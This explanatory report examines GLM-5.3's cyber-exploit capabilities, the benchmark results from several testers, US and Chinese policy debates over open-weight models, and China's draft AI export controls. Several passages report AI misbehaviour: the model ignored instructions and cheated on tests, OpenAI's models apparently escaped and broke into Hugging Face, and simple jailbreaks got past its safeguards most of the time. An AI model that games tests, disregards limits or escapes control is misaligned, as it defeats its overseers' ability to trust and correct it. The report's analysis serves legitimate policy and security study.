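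Z.ai offered to continue the search with OpenVuln, a new service that scans code for vulnerabilities. Open-source maintainers can ask to have their public projects scanned. The service helps them find flaws but not repair them.

### How the testers' scores compare

CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September. Twelve days later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues published *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026), which reports tests they ran at Anthropic. *GLM-5.3 riesgo cibernético* (Blanco, 2026) summarises both sets of results. The table shows them alongside Z.ai's own scores.

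| Tester | What it measured | GLM-5.3 | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | CyberGym: known flaws reproduced, out of 1,507 | 84.5% | GLM-5.2 77.2%, Mythos 5 83.8% |
| Z.ai | ExploitBench: share of milestones reached | 54.4% | GLM-5.2 24.4%, Mythos 5 78.0% |
| Z.ai | ExploitGym: tasks solved within six hours, out of 869 | 130 | GLM-5.2 39, GPT-5.6 Sol 293 |
| CAISI | Overall cyber capability | Strongest open-weight model so far | About four months behind the best US models |
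| Anthropic | ExploitBench: complete exploits in 410 attempts | 50 | Mythos Preview 56 |
| Anthropic | Attempts that took full control of a program's execution, on 100 further tasks | 4% | GLM-5.2 0%, Mythos Preview 6% |

Z.ai bases its claim to have beaten Mythos 5, which its table lists under the public name Fable 5, on CyberGym, a test that no longer separates strong models well. Every model in Z.ai's comparison scored between 77% and 85% on CyberGym, while the same models ranged from 24% to 78% on ExploitBench. CyberGym also gives the model a description of the flaw it has to reproduce, so it measures only part of what finding an unknown flaw requires.

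The two ExploitBench results look very different mainly because Z.ai reported the share of milestones reached, while Anthropic counted only complete exploits. A model that reached nine of the 16 milestones for every flaw, but never finished an exploit, would score 56% by Z.ai's method and zero by Anthropic's. Mythos Preview, for example, reached 57% of the milestones in CAISI's July test, but completed an exploit in only 14% of its attempts in Anthropic's test.

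The testers also chose different models to compare GLM-5.3 with. Anthropic compared it with Mythos Preview, which it had announced in April but withheld, and found the two nearly equal. They were six exploits apart in 410 attempts, a difference small enough to be chance. Z.ai compared it with the newest closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI as of August, which were well ahead in building exploits.

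The number of attempts and the time limit also affect the scores. For ExploitBench, Z.ai ran each task three times and credited the model with every milestone it reached in any run, which gives a higher score than the average run would. On ExploitGym, raising the time limit from two hours to six increased the number of tasks solved from 105 to 130. Even the same tester's results vary a little. CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21% on ExploitBench in its own report and at 24% in the joint report on Kimi K3 two weeks later.

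Z.ai stood to benefit from high scores, but its ExploitBench figures for GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 are almost identical to those in the joint report by AISI and CAISI. This is some reason to trust its method, unless Z.ai copied the Kimi K3 figures from published results.

Two other organisations published test results in late October. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing exploits, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). The security research company Irregular tested the model on 13 multi-stage attack scenarios. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had seen from an openly available model.

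Benchmarks usually give the model a flaw to work on. In a test closer to a real search, Anthropic also paired GLM-5.3 with a security expert for a day. With less than an hour of the expert's attention, the model found several unknown flaws in a popular browser and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. Anthropic says it reported the flaws to the browser's maker. Epoch AI, which sells no competing model, later used GLM-5.3 to build a similar page that worked against Firefox.

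GLM-5.3 built 50 complete exploits in Anthropic's test, which also weakens an argument in DeepLearning.AI's earlier article on the model. The article cited Kimi K3's failure to build any as a sign that the alarm about open-weight models "may exceed the threat".

### How well the safeguards held

Fasano and colleagues report that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests, depending on the technique. None of them worked against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic concluded that Z.ai had released the model "without meaningful safeguards".

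The test measured whether the model would cooperate with an attacker but didn't run any of the code the model wrote, a limitation Blanco cites from The Decoder, a news site. A model that agrees to help may still write an exploit that fails, so the percentages don't measure how many attacks would have succeeded.

Better refusal training would hardly have stopped determined attackers, since several developers published versions without the refusals within days of the release, as Blanco reports. Refusal training still slows down people who use the original model through an ordinary service, but a failure rate of 64% is poor protection against misuse by them.

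Anthropic competes with Z.ai, which affects the two halves of its report differently. It gains nothing commercially by announcing that a much cheaper model nearly matches one of its own at exploits, though the finding supports its earlier warnings that such capabilities would spread. But its claim about safeguards favours its products. Using Claude as the only comparison also helped its case, because some other closed models do badly. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that testers at the non-profit FAR.AI got past the safeguards of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5 with hundreds of universal jailbreaks. However, Google and xAI can repair their models after release.

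Defenders also have reason to be careful with GLM-5.3, because a model that disregards limits could attack systems that a penetration tester has no permission to touch. Irregular found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions, and *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model broke the rules of some tests to get results.

### From Mythos Preview to public weights in 143 days

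Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April (Chmura, 2026, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*). Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights 143 days later. If it had published them with its announcement, the interval would have been 129 days, so the delay lengthened it by about a tenth.

The figure fits AISI's range of four to seven months and is close to CAISI's estimate of about four. At least for exploits, an open-weight model has now repeated April's jump without the lag growing, which AISI had left as an open question in July. In June, Anthropic expected other companies to have models of this class in 6 to 12 months, but the first open-weight one took less than three.

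But 143 days is only a rough measure of the lag. Anthropic had Mythos Preview before announcing it, which would make the true interval longer. The two models are also nearly equal only in the exploit tests. Mythos Preview completed "The Last Ones" in three of ten attempts, but nobody has published a run of GLM-5.3 on it, and Irregular's scenarios suggest that long attacks remain hard for GLM-5.3. For most of those 143 days, defenders found flaws much faster than they could fix them.

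GLM-5.3 is too large to run on an ordinary laptop. It has 753 billion parameters, so even a compressed copy that stores each one in a single byte takes up about 750 gigabytes of memory. Running it requires a server with several specialised chips. But people can rent such a server, or rent access to the model from companies that host open-weight models. Z.ai's page on Hugging Face has recorded about 410,000 downloads in a single month, including automated and repeated ones.

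### Has anyone used GLM-5.3 in an attack?

On 6 October, more than five weeks after the release, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued in his newsletter *Interconnects* that the warnings had been exaggerated. He wrote that GLM-5.3 had reached the level that made Mythos Preview seem so dangerous, yet there was "little public evidence that much has changed". Nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. He thought that even if Mythos Preview's weights had leaked in April, the world would have been "more or less fine", with more incidents but no sudden leap in risk. In his view, people who called for restrictions had made a testable prediction that was failing.

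Lambert's argument is strong against the most extreme forecasts. If attackers had used the model to shut down hospitals or power grids in many countries, people would have noticed, even if no one could tell which model was used. The absence of such attacks in September is therefore evidence that publishing such a model does not lead to immediate catastrophe.

The lack of public reports is much weaker evidence about ordinary crime. Suppose criminals used GLM-5.3 in 100 break-ins during the first month. Half of the victims notice within the month, investigators can identify the model in one of every 20 cases they see, and half of those findings become public. These invented numbers would produce about one public report on average, with a nearly three in ten chance of none. With 1,000 break-ins, at least one report would be almost certain. So the lack of reports can rule out very widespread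 use, but not a hundred serious intrusions.

Blanco reports that Lambert also pointed out that public reports link most known AI-assisted attacks to closed models. This may be partly because Anthropic and OpenAI can find attackers in their own logs, and both have published what they found, while Z.ai has no logs of what people do with their own copies of its models. Attack tools such as ARTEX also make it harder to identify the model used, because finding the tool on a victim's network does not reveal which model was directing it.

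Five weeks was also a short time for criminals to adopt a new model and for victims to discover attacks. In April, Chmura had expected such models to lead first to more attacks on publicly known flaws that owners had not patched. In one of Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3, an exploit for a published vulnerability cost only $20.40. Such attacks would look much like those that criminals carried out before they had AI, so an increase might go unnoticed for months.

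Later in October, companies disclosed so many critical vulnerabilities that people began calling the month "Black October". The affected software included the programming language PHP and the code-sharing service GitLab. The Wall Street Journal reported that the specialists who respond to break-ins were under strain, and the cryptocurrency exchange Binance paused withdrawals after a suspected theft of billions of dollars. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) took these events as a sign that the cyber risks of AI models had started to materialise.

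They do not establish that GLM-5.3 was responsible. Disclosures would also surge if defenders were using strong models to find and report flaws, and many defenders were using closed models. Large cryptocurrency thefts were common before AI models could write exploits, as Lambert acknowledged. But attackers learn where to look from each disclosure, and those with GLM-5.3 could now build an exploit before slower organisations had installed the patch.

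On 30 October, Lambert largely kept to his position, though he wrote that he was "nervous about it" and was no cybersecurity expert. He conceded that "fine" was perhaps the wrong word for an expensive period in which the whole software industry would have to change how it worked. He still expected people to muddle through, and he saw open-weight models as a counterweight because they give defenders access to the same capabilities as attackers.

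## The dispute over restricting Chinese open-weight models

By the time Z.ai published GLM-5.3, officials in Washington had been arguing for weeks about whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models. Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced on 16 July 2026, had alarmed them. The model rivalled the best US models in several areas at a much lower price, though it was well behind them at building exploits. Officials discussed sanctions on Chinese developers and limits on the use of their models in the United States, but by mid-October they had imposed neither.

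### What officials considered and what they did

The administration had considered some of these ideas in 2025. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese developers to its Entity List and drafted supply-chain rules aimed at their models. The White House considered letting US companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for any breach. Officials who feared stifling innovation stopped these plans. The Next Web's *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* reports that an interagency panel also approved listing DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies, but the administration held off.

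In July 2026 the White House chief of staff and the Treasury and Commerce secretaries again considered whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, which summarises New York Times reporting, lists sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on US cloud companies doing business with the models' developers as options. After technology companies protested, the administration turned to making American models more competitive.

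Officials distinguished between publishing a model and copying one. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of covertly distilling Anthropic's Fable, but defended open models and ordinary distillation. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table" for such copying. These penalties would punish a developer for how it trained a model, so they would not cover a dangerous model trained without copying another.

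The measures that followed are narrower than a ban. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes two bills about government purchasing, and *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (ABC News, 2026) describes a new rule on chips.

| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| General ban on use by US companies | Not imposed as of mid-October 2026 |
| Entity List entries over distillation | None as of mid-October 2026 |
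| China FIREWALL Act: no federal use of Chinese models or of software built on them | Introduced in the House on 1 October |
| Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill: no Defense Department use of listed Chinese models or models derived from them | Proposed |
| Commerce rule on remote access to advanced US chips: some overseas data centres must identify their end users | In force since 16 November |

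The purchasing bills could also affect products sold outside government. A US company that builds its product on a Chinese model could lose its government customers, so it might drop the model entirely instead of maintaining two versions.

On 20 November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party published the results of a seven-month investigation. They found that US companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely, often in ways that are hard to track, and that the United States has no competitive alternative at the same price. Their recommendations include building such an alternative, finding out which models are in use, and penalising illicit distillation.

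### The positions in their own words

Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 other organisations published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, on 24 July. The original signatories (Nvidia, 2026) include Hugging Face, Mistral and the Linux Foundation, but not Google, OpenAI, Amazon or Anthropic. Google and OpenAI signed within days, and a later copy (Microsoft, 2026) has more than 250 names, including Amazon and SpaceX but still not Anthropic. Eight of the 11 launch partners in Anthropic's Project Glasswing signed, so early access to a withheld model did not stop them from supporting open ones.

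The letter never mentions China. The signatories argue that open weights spread the benefits of AI, strengthen competition and let customers control their own data. They concede that developers lose control of published weights and that altered versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". They ask for computing power for start-ups, shared training resources and targeted legal remedies for unlawful copying, and they oppose "premature restrictions". They do not name any capability that would justify keeping a model's weights private.

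Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied on 27 July in a post on the Anthropic website. He wrote that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models", and called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build stronger AI than the United States has and use it for conquest or repression. Such a government might never publish its most dangerous model. He also worries about criminals using open-weight models for cyber or biological attacks. He made three proposals:

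- The United States should not sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them, and should crack down on smuggling. Amodei thinks China cannot overtake US models without US chips.
- It should deter industrial-scale distillation, which lets a developer build a better model than its supply of chips would otherwise allow.
- All sufficiently capable models, open and closed, should go through mandatory safety tests before release.

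Only the third proposal would directly stop a developer from publishing a dangerous model. The first two would slow Chinese developers down, whether or not they publish their weights.

OpenAI's position is less clear. It signed the letter and has published its own open-weight models. A spokesperson said that Chinese progress was "not an argument against openness" but showed the need for a national framework to evaluate models quickly and get the strongest tools to defenders. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* notes that the company has not explained how this would work. The New York Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had both pushed for restrictions on Chinese rivals, but OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he had not taken part in any conversations with officials about a ban.

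Brockman's August post, which warned about GLM-5.3, was mainly advice to security teams. According to The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models' cyber skills*, he told them to give their staff AI agents, clear their backlog of known flaws and gradually automate how they handle alerts. He had tried an agent on his personal website, where it found 13 problems in about 15 minutes and spent roughly an hour fixing them. Repairs are harder for a company with thousands of connected systems than for one person with a simple site.

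### Does wide access favour defenders?

The security researcher Joshua Saxe makes the defensive case in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (2026). He argues that defenders outnumber attackers, have more computing power and can check their software before attackers see it. He expects AI to change less for skilled attackers because they can already break into almost any organisation. Defenders are losing, he argues, so they have a strong reason to adopt AI quickly.

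Amodei thinks attackers are at least as likely as defenders to gain more. His example is biology, where a capable model might help someone make a pandemic virus quickly, while producing and distributing a vaccine takes years. The example applies only partly to software, because repairing software is easier than vaccinating a population. But repairs were also the weak point in Project Glasswing.

Saxe wrote on 1 July that attackers had not made the leap that supporters of restriction predicted. Evidence since then has been less favourable to his claim. Besides the attacks with ARTEX and similar tools, the House committees describe breaches at several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October. According to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese open-source attack tool with a DeepSeek model.

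Saxe's argument also depends on defenders acting. He wants them to use AI to close exposed administrator pages, replace outdated software and remove excessive privileges, which would help even against attackers without AI. Publishing a stronger model makes some of this easier, but doesn't supply the staff or the authority to do it. His conclusion holds best for organisations that can act on what a model finds.

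### What Hugging Face's investigation showed

The best evidence for the defensive argument comes from Hugging Face, the hosting platform that OpenAI's escaped models broke into in July. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that its staff had a log of more than 17,000 actions by the intruder and wanted AI agents to reconstruct the attack from it, work out which passwords and keys the intruder had touched, and separate real damage from decoys.

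Hugging Face first tried to analyze the log with leading models through commercial services. The log was full of real attack commands and exploits, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The disclosure did not name the models, but another Hugging Face post, quoted in Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026), identified Claude Opus and Fable. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers and finished in hours what would usually take days. The stolen credentials in the log also never left the company.

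This is a real advantage of open weights that arose during an emergency. But the case supports a narrower claim than the open letter makes. GLM-5.2 was already public and was much weaker than the best closed models at building exploits, so the case doesn't show that defenders need someone to publish the strongest model available. No one ran a controlled comparison to find out how often the closed models refused or how much GLM-5.2 contributed.

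A provider could also solve the problem by verifying investigators in advance. Anthropic's programme for verified defenders, which opened to applications in October, covers responses to attacks. But Anthropic aims to decide on applications within two days, which is too slow for a company that applies after discovering an intruder, and the company would still have to send the log outside its own computers. Hugging Face advises having a capable model vetted and ready to run before an incident. It added that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

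### Whom a ban would bind

Amodei argues against banning US companies from using the models because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". A bank in Ohio would obey such a ban, but a ransomware gang abroad would download the model anyway. A cloud ban would make it harder for the gang to rent a server in the United States, but it could rent one elsewhere. A national ban aimed at cybercrime would therefore mostly take tools away from defenders.

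Punishing the developer is not much more promising. Z.ai was already on the Entity List when it published GLM-5.3, so being listed does not stop a company from releasing the models it manages to train.

The case for a ban is stronger if the aim is to reduce dependence on China. The House committees compare Chinese models to Huawei's network equipment, which small US carriers bought because it was cheap and good. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. Models may be harder to find than equipment, because a supplier can alter one, rename it and build it into another product. The committees also warn that a Chinese model's behaviour may differ in ways that ordinary tests miss. Saxe shares this concern, and thinks the risk of Chinese-controlled models running commands on American servers "dramatically outweighs" the risk that attackers will adopt American open-weight models,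 though he offers no estimate of either.

Rules on government purchasing address this risk where it matters most, with fewer drawbacks than a general ban. They would not stop criminals from using the models, and their supporters should not suggest otherwise.

### Power, leadership and profit

The open letter argues that relying on a few closed models creates "single points of failure" and leaves critical technology in a few hands. Customers experienced such a failure in June, when Anthropic switched off Fable 5 worldwide in response to one government letter. If they had held copies of an open-weight model, nobody could have taken those away.

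But open weights limit a developer's power only over the versions that people already have. Few organisations can afford to train a competitive model, so customers still depend on those few for the next one. The House committees say that some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its best models. Most small firms would also have to rent Kimi K3 from a larger company, because the model is so large that Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips to run it.

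The Brookings commentary warns that rules which penalise open models at home would let other countries take the lead. It compares a ban on Chinese models with US tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which it says left Americans with higher prices and less choice while Chinese manufacturers took over foreign markets. The comparison works well against a ban that only shields US companies from competition, but less well against a safety test that applies equally to every developer selling in the United States. Such a test could still disadvantage American open-weight developers abroad if their Chinese rivals publish untested models there. Saxe and the House committees both want stronger American open models, and some are appearing. Reflection AI, a US start-up backed by Nvidia, released its first open model in October.

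Nearly everyone in the dispute has money at stake. Amodei acknowledges that a ban would protect US AI companies from competition, but says this was never his goal. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, accused the leading closed developers of wanting the government to eliminate their open competitors. On the other side, Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, and Microsoft and Google sell access to those models.

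Either side may have a financial motive for its position. Commey (2026) points out in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that a closed developer earns money from restricted access even when the restriction adds no security. A company can also profit from publishing a model that undercuts a rival, while the victims of misuse bear the harm. These motives are a good reason to ask for independent evidence, but they can't settle whether a release is dangerous.

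### A model of who is delayed

Commey models part of the dispute mathematically, comparing four policies: keeping control of access, giving selected defenders a head start before publication, publishing weights with safeguards, and publishing them with minimal restrictions. In the model, skilled attackers, casual attackers and defenders might use the capability.

If a developer withholds its model, skilled attackers and defenders look for a substitute, for instance by stealing weights or waiting for a rival's release. Each group *i* finds one at a constant rate λᵢ, so its average wait is 1/λᵢ years and its chance of having one after *t* years is 1 − e^(−λᵢt). The groups' waits are independent, and any substitute they find is fully adequate. Skilled attackers can remove a published model's safeguards, but the safeguards partly deter casual attackers. Publication also carries a one-time penalty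 because nobody can recall the weights.

Withholding gives skilled attackers more time with the capability than defenders if and only if the attackers find substitutes faster (λ is higher for attackers than for defenders). That alone doesn't make publication better, because the model also includes what casual attackers would gain, how much good or harm each group does, and the downside of irreversibility.

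Commey's illustrative rates for finding a substitute for the model are 0.95 for skilled attackers and 0.70 for defenders. Suppose the model is equally useful to every group, and that casual attackers have no other way to get it. After a year, publication helps only those who would not have found a substitute by then. It therefore adds e^(−λᵢt) units of capability to each group, where λᵢ is the group's rate and t is one year.

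| Group | Average wait without publication | Chance of a substitute within a year | Capability added by publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled attackers | 1.05 years | 61% | 0.39 |
| Defenders | 1.43 years | 50% | 0.50 |
| Casual attackers | No substitute | 0% | 1.00 |

If a unit of capability does as much good with defenders as it does harm with skilled attackers, publication does 0.11 more good than harm before counting casual attackers, who gain a full unit. Withholding is therefore better if a casual attacker does more than about a ninth of the harm a skilled one does with the same capability, even if irreversibility adds no harm. With other rates, such as 0.2 for skilled attackers and 1.5 for defenders, withholding looks better even before counting casual attackers, because publication adds 0.82 units to skilled attackers and only 0.22 to defenders.

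The model also gives the chance that a head start works, meaning that a typical selected defender has protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before publication. For a head start of τ years it is

μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)),

where μ is the rate at which selected defenders put protection in place and λ is the skilled attackers' rate. Commey sets μ at 2.5, an average of about five months. With these rates, a delay of two weeks, like Z.ai's, would succeed about 9% of the time, and a delay of a year about 70%.

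The overall ranking depends heavily on the inputs. With Commey's baseline inputs, a head start of 1.72 years ranks first, followed by publication with safeguards, controlled access and minimal restrictions. But 1.72 years is close to the model's two-year maximum, so Commey warns against reading it as a recommendation. He also tried 2,048 combinations of 13 inputs. Publication with safeguards was best in 43.6% of them, the head start in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and minimal restrictions in 6.8%. These percentages depend on the ranges he chose for the inputs, so they are not probabilities. Controlled access was best in 7.7% of combinations with narrower ranges and 32.3% with wider ones.

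The results for controlled access depend especially on two inputs, casual misuse and the benefits of openness. Controlled access came out best in 2.5% of cases in the lowest quarter of the range for casual misuse and 38.2% in the highest. Its share fell from 31.5% to 6.5% as the assumed benefits of openness grew. Nobody has measured either input, or the rates at which attackers and defenders find substitutes. AISI's estimate of the lag measures when a comparable model appears, which may be well before a particular gang or hospital can use it.

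The release of GLM-5.3 gave attackers and defenders a substitute on the same day, whereas Commey's model also assumes that the time attackers wait for one is independent of the time defenders wait. GLM-5.3's safeguards were easy to get past, whereas the model's baseline values have safeguards deterring 62% of casual misuse. For these reasons, the model is more useful for identifying what a developer must find out than for choosing a policy.

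### Tiered release

Tiered release is an option between a ban and unrestricted publication, in which a developer opens a model only as far as the evidence of safety allows. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes that most models stay fully open. For the most capable ones, developers could let verified researchers download the weights, as medical databases such as UK Biobank do with sensitive records, or let people use the model in a closed environment without access to its weights. Evaluators such as AISI would help set the safety thresholds. A developer would then make a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the model meets them.

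The table combines these tiers with the defender head start, and with evidence that Commey thinks a release review should collect.

| Tier | Evidence it would demand |
|---|---|
| Weights open to anyone | Tests of an altered version against specific threats, a comparison with models already available, and an estimate of how many casual attackers it would newly enable |
| Selected defenders first, then anyone | Tested patches, coverage of widely used open-source software, and signs that defenders will finish before attackers get an equivalent |
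| Weights for verified researchers | A clear scientific benefit, checks on identity, and recipients with security good enough to prevent leaks |
| Use without the weights | Monitoring that catches abuse, and a quick way for genuine investigators to get past the filters |
| No outside access | Test results showing a danger that the other tiers could not contain |

GLM-5.3 would probably have failed the first test in August, because no other open-weight model was nearly as good at building exploits. It would also have had trouble passing the second after a delay of only two weeks. Releasing it only to verified researchers would have been the natural choice, though this would have somewhat disadvantaged the small security teams that Z.ai wanted to help.

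The third tier is fragile because a single leaked copy turns it into the first. Verification also takes money and staff, which Özcan and colleagues expect developers to provide. The larger problem is that one developer's caution achieves little if another publishes an equivalent model. In Özcan and colleagues' example from 2025, Anthropic warned that Claude Opus 4 might help people make weapons of mass destruction, while DeepSeek's open-weight R1 scored higher on general tests and carried few restrictions.

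Tiers for the most capable models and the mandatory tests that Amodei proposes would therefore need China's participation. Amodei thinks limited cooperation is possible, at least on biological weapons, because China has its own reasons to fear them. Saxe doubts that the two governments could coordinate to stop such capabilities from spreading, given their record on Taiwan, Iran and climate change.

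## China's draft export controls on AI attack technology

On 16 October 2026, seven weeks after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, China's commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft would ban exports of technology that uses AI to write or alter malicious code, and require a licence to export technology that uses AI to find vulnerabilities. Chinese developers could still publish most open-weight models with little delay, and the controls would not apply to weights already public.

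### What the ministries propose

The proposal would revise a catalogue that China has kept since 2001. As the commerce ministry explained in July 2025, companies may not export a "prohibited" technology and need a licence to export a "restricted" one. They can export any other technology once they register the contract.

In Announcement No. 48 (2026), the two ministries propose 40 additions, of which 12 concern solar power and 5 biomedicine. The 23 AI entries cover large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. Yuyuan Tantian (2026), a commentary account run by China's state broadcaster, outlines some of them in *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* ("What is the 'Chinese AI ban' about?"):

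- **Models trained on sensitive data.** The ministries would prohibit exports of models trained on "core data", the legal category for data that matters most to national security, and restrict those trained on "important data", one level below. The size of the model makes no difference.
- **Agents.** Those above a certain performance level would need a licence. The ministries would prohibit exports of agents built specially or mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work.
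- **Computing hardware.** The entries include chip design and the high-speed links that join chips into large clusters.

Some entries have numerical thresholds. Yuyuan Tantian mentions more than 10²⁶ training operations, more than two trillion parameters, and capabilities among the world's top ten, but does not say whether a model must meet one or all of them. GLM-5.3 is skilled at hacking but has well under two trillion parameters, so size is a poor guide to cyber risk here, as it is in the EU's rules.

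### The two cyber entries

On the day of the announcement, the commerce ministry's spokesperson told reporters that the two cyber entries would be "AI-driven malicious code generation and mutation technology", on the prohibited list, and "AI-assisted vulnerability discovery technology", on the restricted list. The spokesperson said attackers could use the malicious-code technology against critical infrastructure, defence and government systems, or to get around the country's security defences. The ministry is particularly worried about "non-state actors" getting hold of it.

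The ministries treat finding a flaw more leniently than writing attack code, which makes sense because software vendors also need to find flaws. But defenders need working exploits too, and it is unclear whether an exploit written to test a patch would count as malicious code. The spokesperson also described the prohibited technology as AI that "autonomously" drives the generation of malicious code. If the ban requires autonomy, it might not cover a model that writes malware only when a person directs each step.

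The entries are also hard to apply because they describe technology by what it does, and a model like GLM-5.3, which Z.ai trained mainly for programming, does many things. If every model that can write an exploit counts as malicious-code technology, the ban would apply to most strong programming models, but limiting it to specialised systems would miss the general-purpose models that have caused the most concern. The 2013 Wassenaar controls had a similar problem because they defined intrusion software by its function and so also covered ordinary security work.

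### What happens to the flaws themselves

China already regulates what people do with the security flaws they find. Under the *Regulations on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities*, in force since September 2021, a vendor in China must report a flaw in its product to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning about it, so the government learns of many flaws before a patch exists. This can help officials coordinate repairs, but it could also help intelligence services exploit the flaws. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets a shorter reporting deadline, but only for flaws that attackers are already exploiting.

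The 2021 rules encourage researchers to tell the vendor. They forbid giving details of an unpublished flaw to any other foreign organisation or person.

Suppose a researcher in Shanghai uses an AI system to find a flaw in a German company's router. She can report the flaw to the company because it makes the product, but she can't send the report to a foreign coordination centre or a colleague in Singapore until the details are public. If she also wants to send the company her AI system to search the rest of its code, she might need an export licence under the new entry. The ministry says the controls don't cover products made with the listed technologies, but it is hard to distinguish a technology from a product when both are software.

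### Where the controls stop

According to the spokesperson, the basic question is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. That depends largely on how a developer supplies its model.

| How the technology reaches foreign users | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| It is already public, through an open release or an academic paper | No control |
| Customers use a restricted model through an API, app, website or online software service | No control |
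| A lightweight version of a restricted model runs on the customer's own device | No control |
| A developer releases AI technology as open source | Automatic licence |
| A company installs a restricted model on its own cloud servers abroad | Licence, which can be automatic |
| A company installs a restricted model elsewhere abroad | Licence |

The ministry describes automatic licensing as close to "report and export", so a developer would file a notice and could export almost immediately. The exclusion for lightweight versions is hard to reconcile with the rule on installation abroad, because a model on a foreign customer's laptop has left China just as one on a foreign server has. The spokesperson did not say how small a model must be to count as lightweight.

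The controls exclude technology that is already public, including GLM-5.3's weights and copies of free Chinese attack tools such as ARTEX and CyberStrikeAI. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) notes that the proposal does not name GLM-5.3. But Z.ai has not published everything that went into the model. If it sold a foreign company the practice tasks and training methods that made the model good at exploits, the new entries might apply because that technology is not yet public.

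Under the draft, if a programmer in Toronto uses a restricted model on Z.ai's website, neither she nor Z.ai would need a licence, because she receives answers while the model stays on a server in China. Z.ai would need a licence, though probably an automatic one, to move the model to its own cloud in Singapore and run the service from there. The US government took the opposite approach to hosted services in June, when it required a licence before foreigners could use two of Anthropic's hosted models.

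### A first open release

The hardest case is an unpublished model. Suppose Z.ai wants to release the weights of a successor to GLM-5.3 that is much better at building exploits.

If officials regard the successor as restricted technology, Z.ai would apply for an automatic licence and then publish. The ministry's explanation does not list a safety test, a waiting period or early access for defenders as a condition. Z.ai's two-week delay in August was therefore more than the proposal would require.

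If officials regard it as prohibited technology, the rules can be read in two ways. The first is that Z.ai could publish under an automatic licence, because the ministry offers these for open releases of "AI technology" without limiting them to restricted items, a limit it does state for some exports of biomedical technology. The second is that Z.ai could not publish, because the catalogue provides licences only for restricted technologies and companies may not export prohibited ones. The second reading seems more likely, and would make China's rules on publishing weights stricter than those of the EU, California or New York.

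If Z.ai defied such a ban, officials could punish the company, but the released weights would then count as public technology and fall outside the controls.

Although the catalogue is not yet final, developers have had to register exports of the listed technologies with the commerce ministry since 16 October, including exports already under way. They must describe the technology and its use, and give the recipient, destination and expected value. Registration applies when a company sells a technology abroad, licenses it for foreign use or comes under foreign ownership, and in other cases that the ministry names. An open licence arguably allows foreign use, but the registration form, like a Western licence application, is designed for exports to a named recipient.

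Registration has not stopped open releases. Yuyuan Tantian reported on 23 October that the Chinese developers DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open releases and overseas licensing. It did not name the models or say whether any had strong hacking skills, so the report is little evidence of how officials would treat a model with such skills.

### How the proposal came about

Officials began work on the draft in the first half of 2026, according to Yuyuan Tantian, and consulted research institutes, industry bodies and leading companies. Two lawyers who took part said the technical limits for some AI entries had changed since an early version to keep up with the industry.

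AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) cites a July Reuters report that authorities had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about possibly restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. The article adds that the abilities of models like Claude Mythos Preview had worried Beijing and led Chinese companies to try to develop their own versions. In his speech to the World AI Conference the same month, President Xi Jinping urged countries to encourage open source and sharing.

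The October proposal is closer to Xi's speech than to the restrictions under discussion in July. It does not restrict foreigners' access to hosted models, and it makes most open releases easy. However, it creates a list that the ministries can add more models to later, and a registration system through which they learn what developers plan to send abroad.

### Safety, industry or bargaining?

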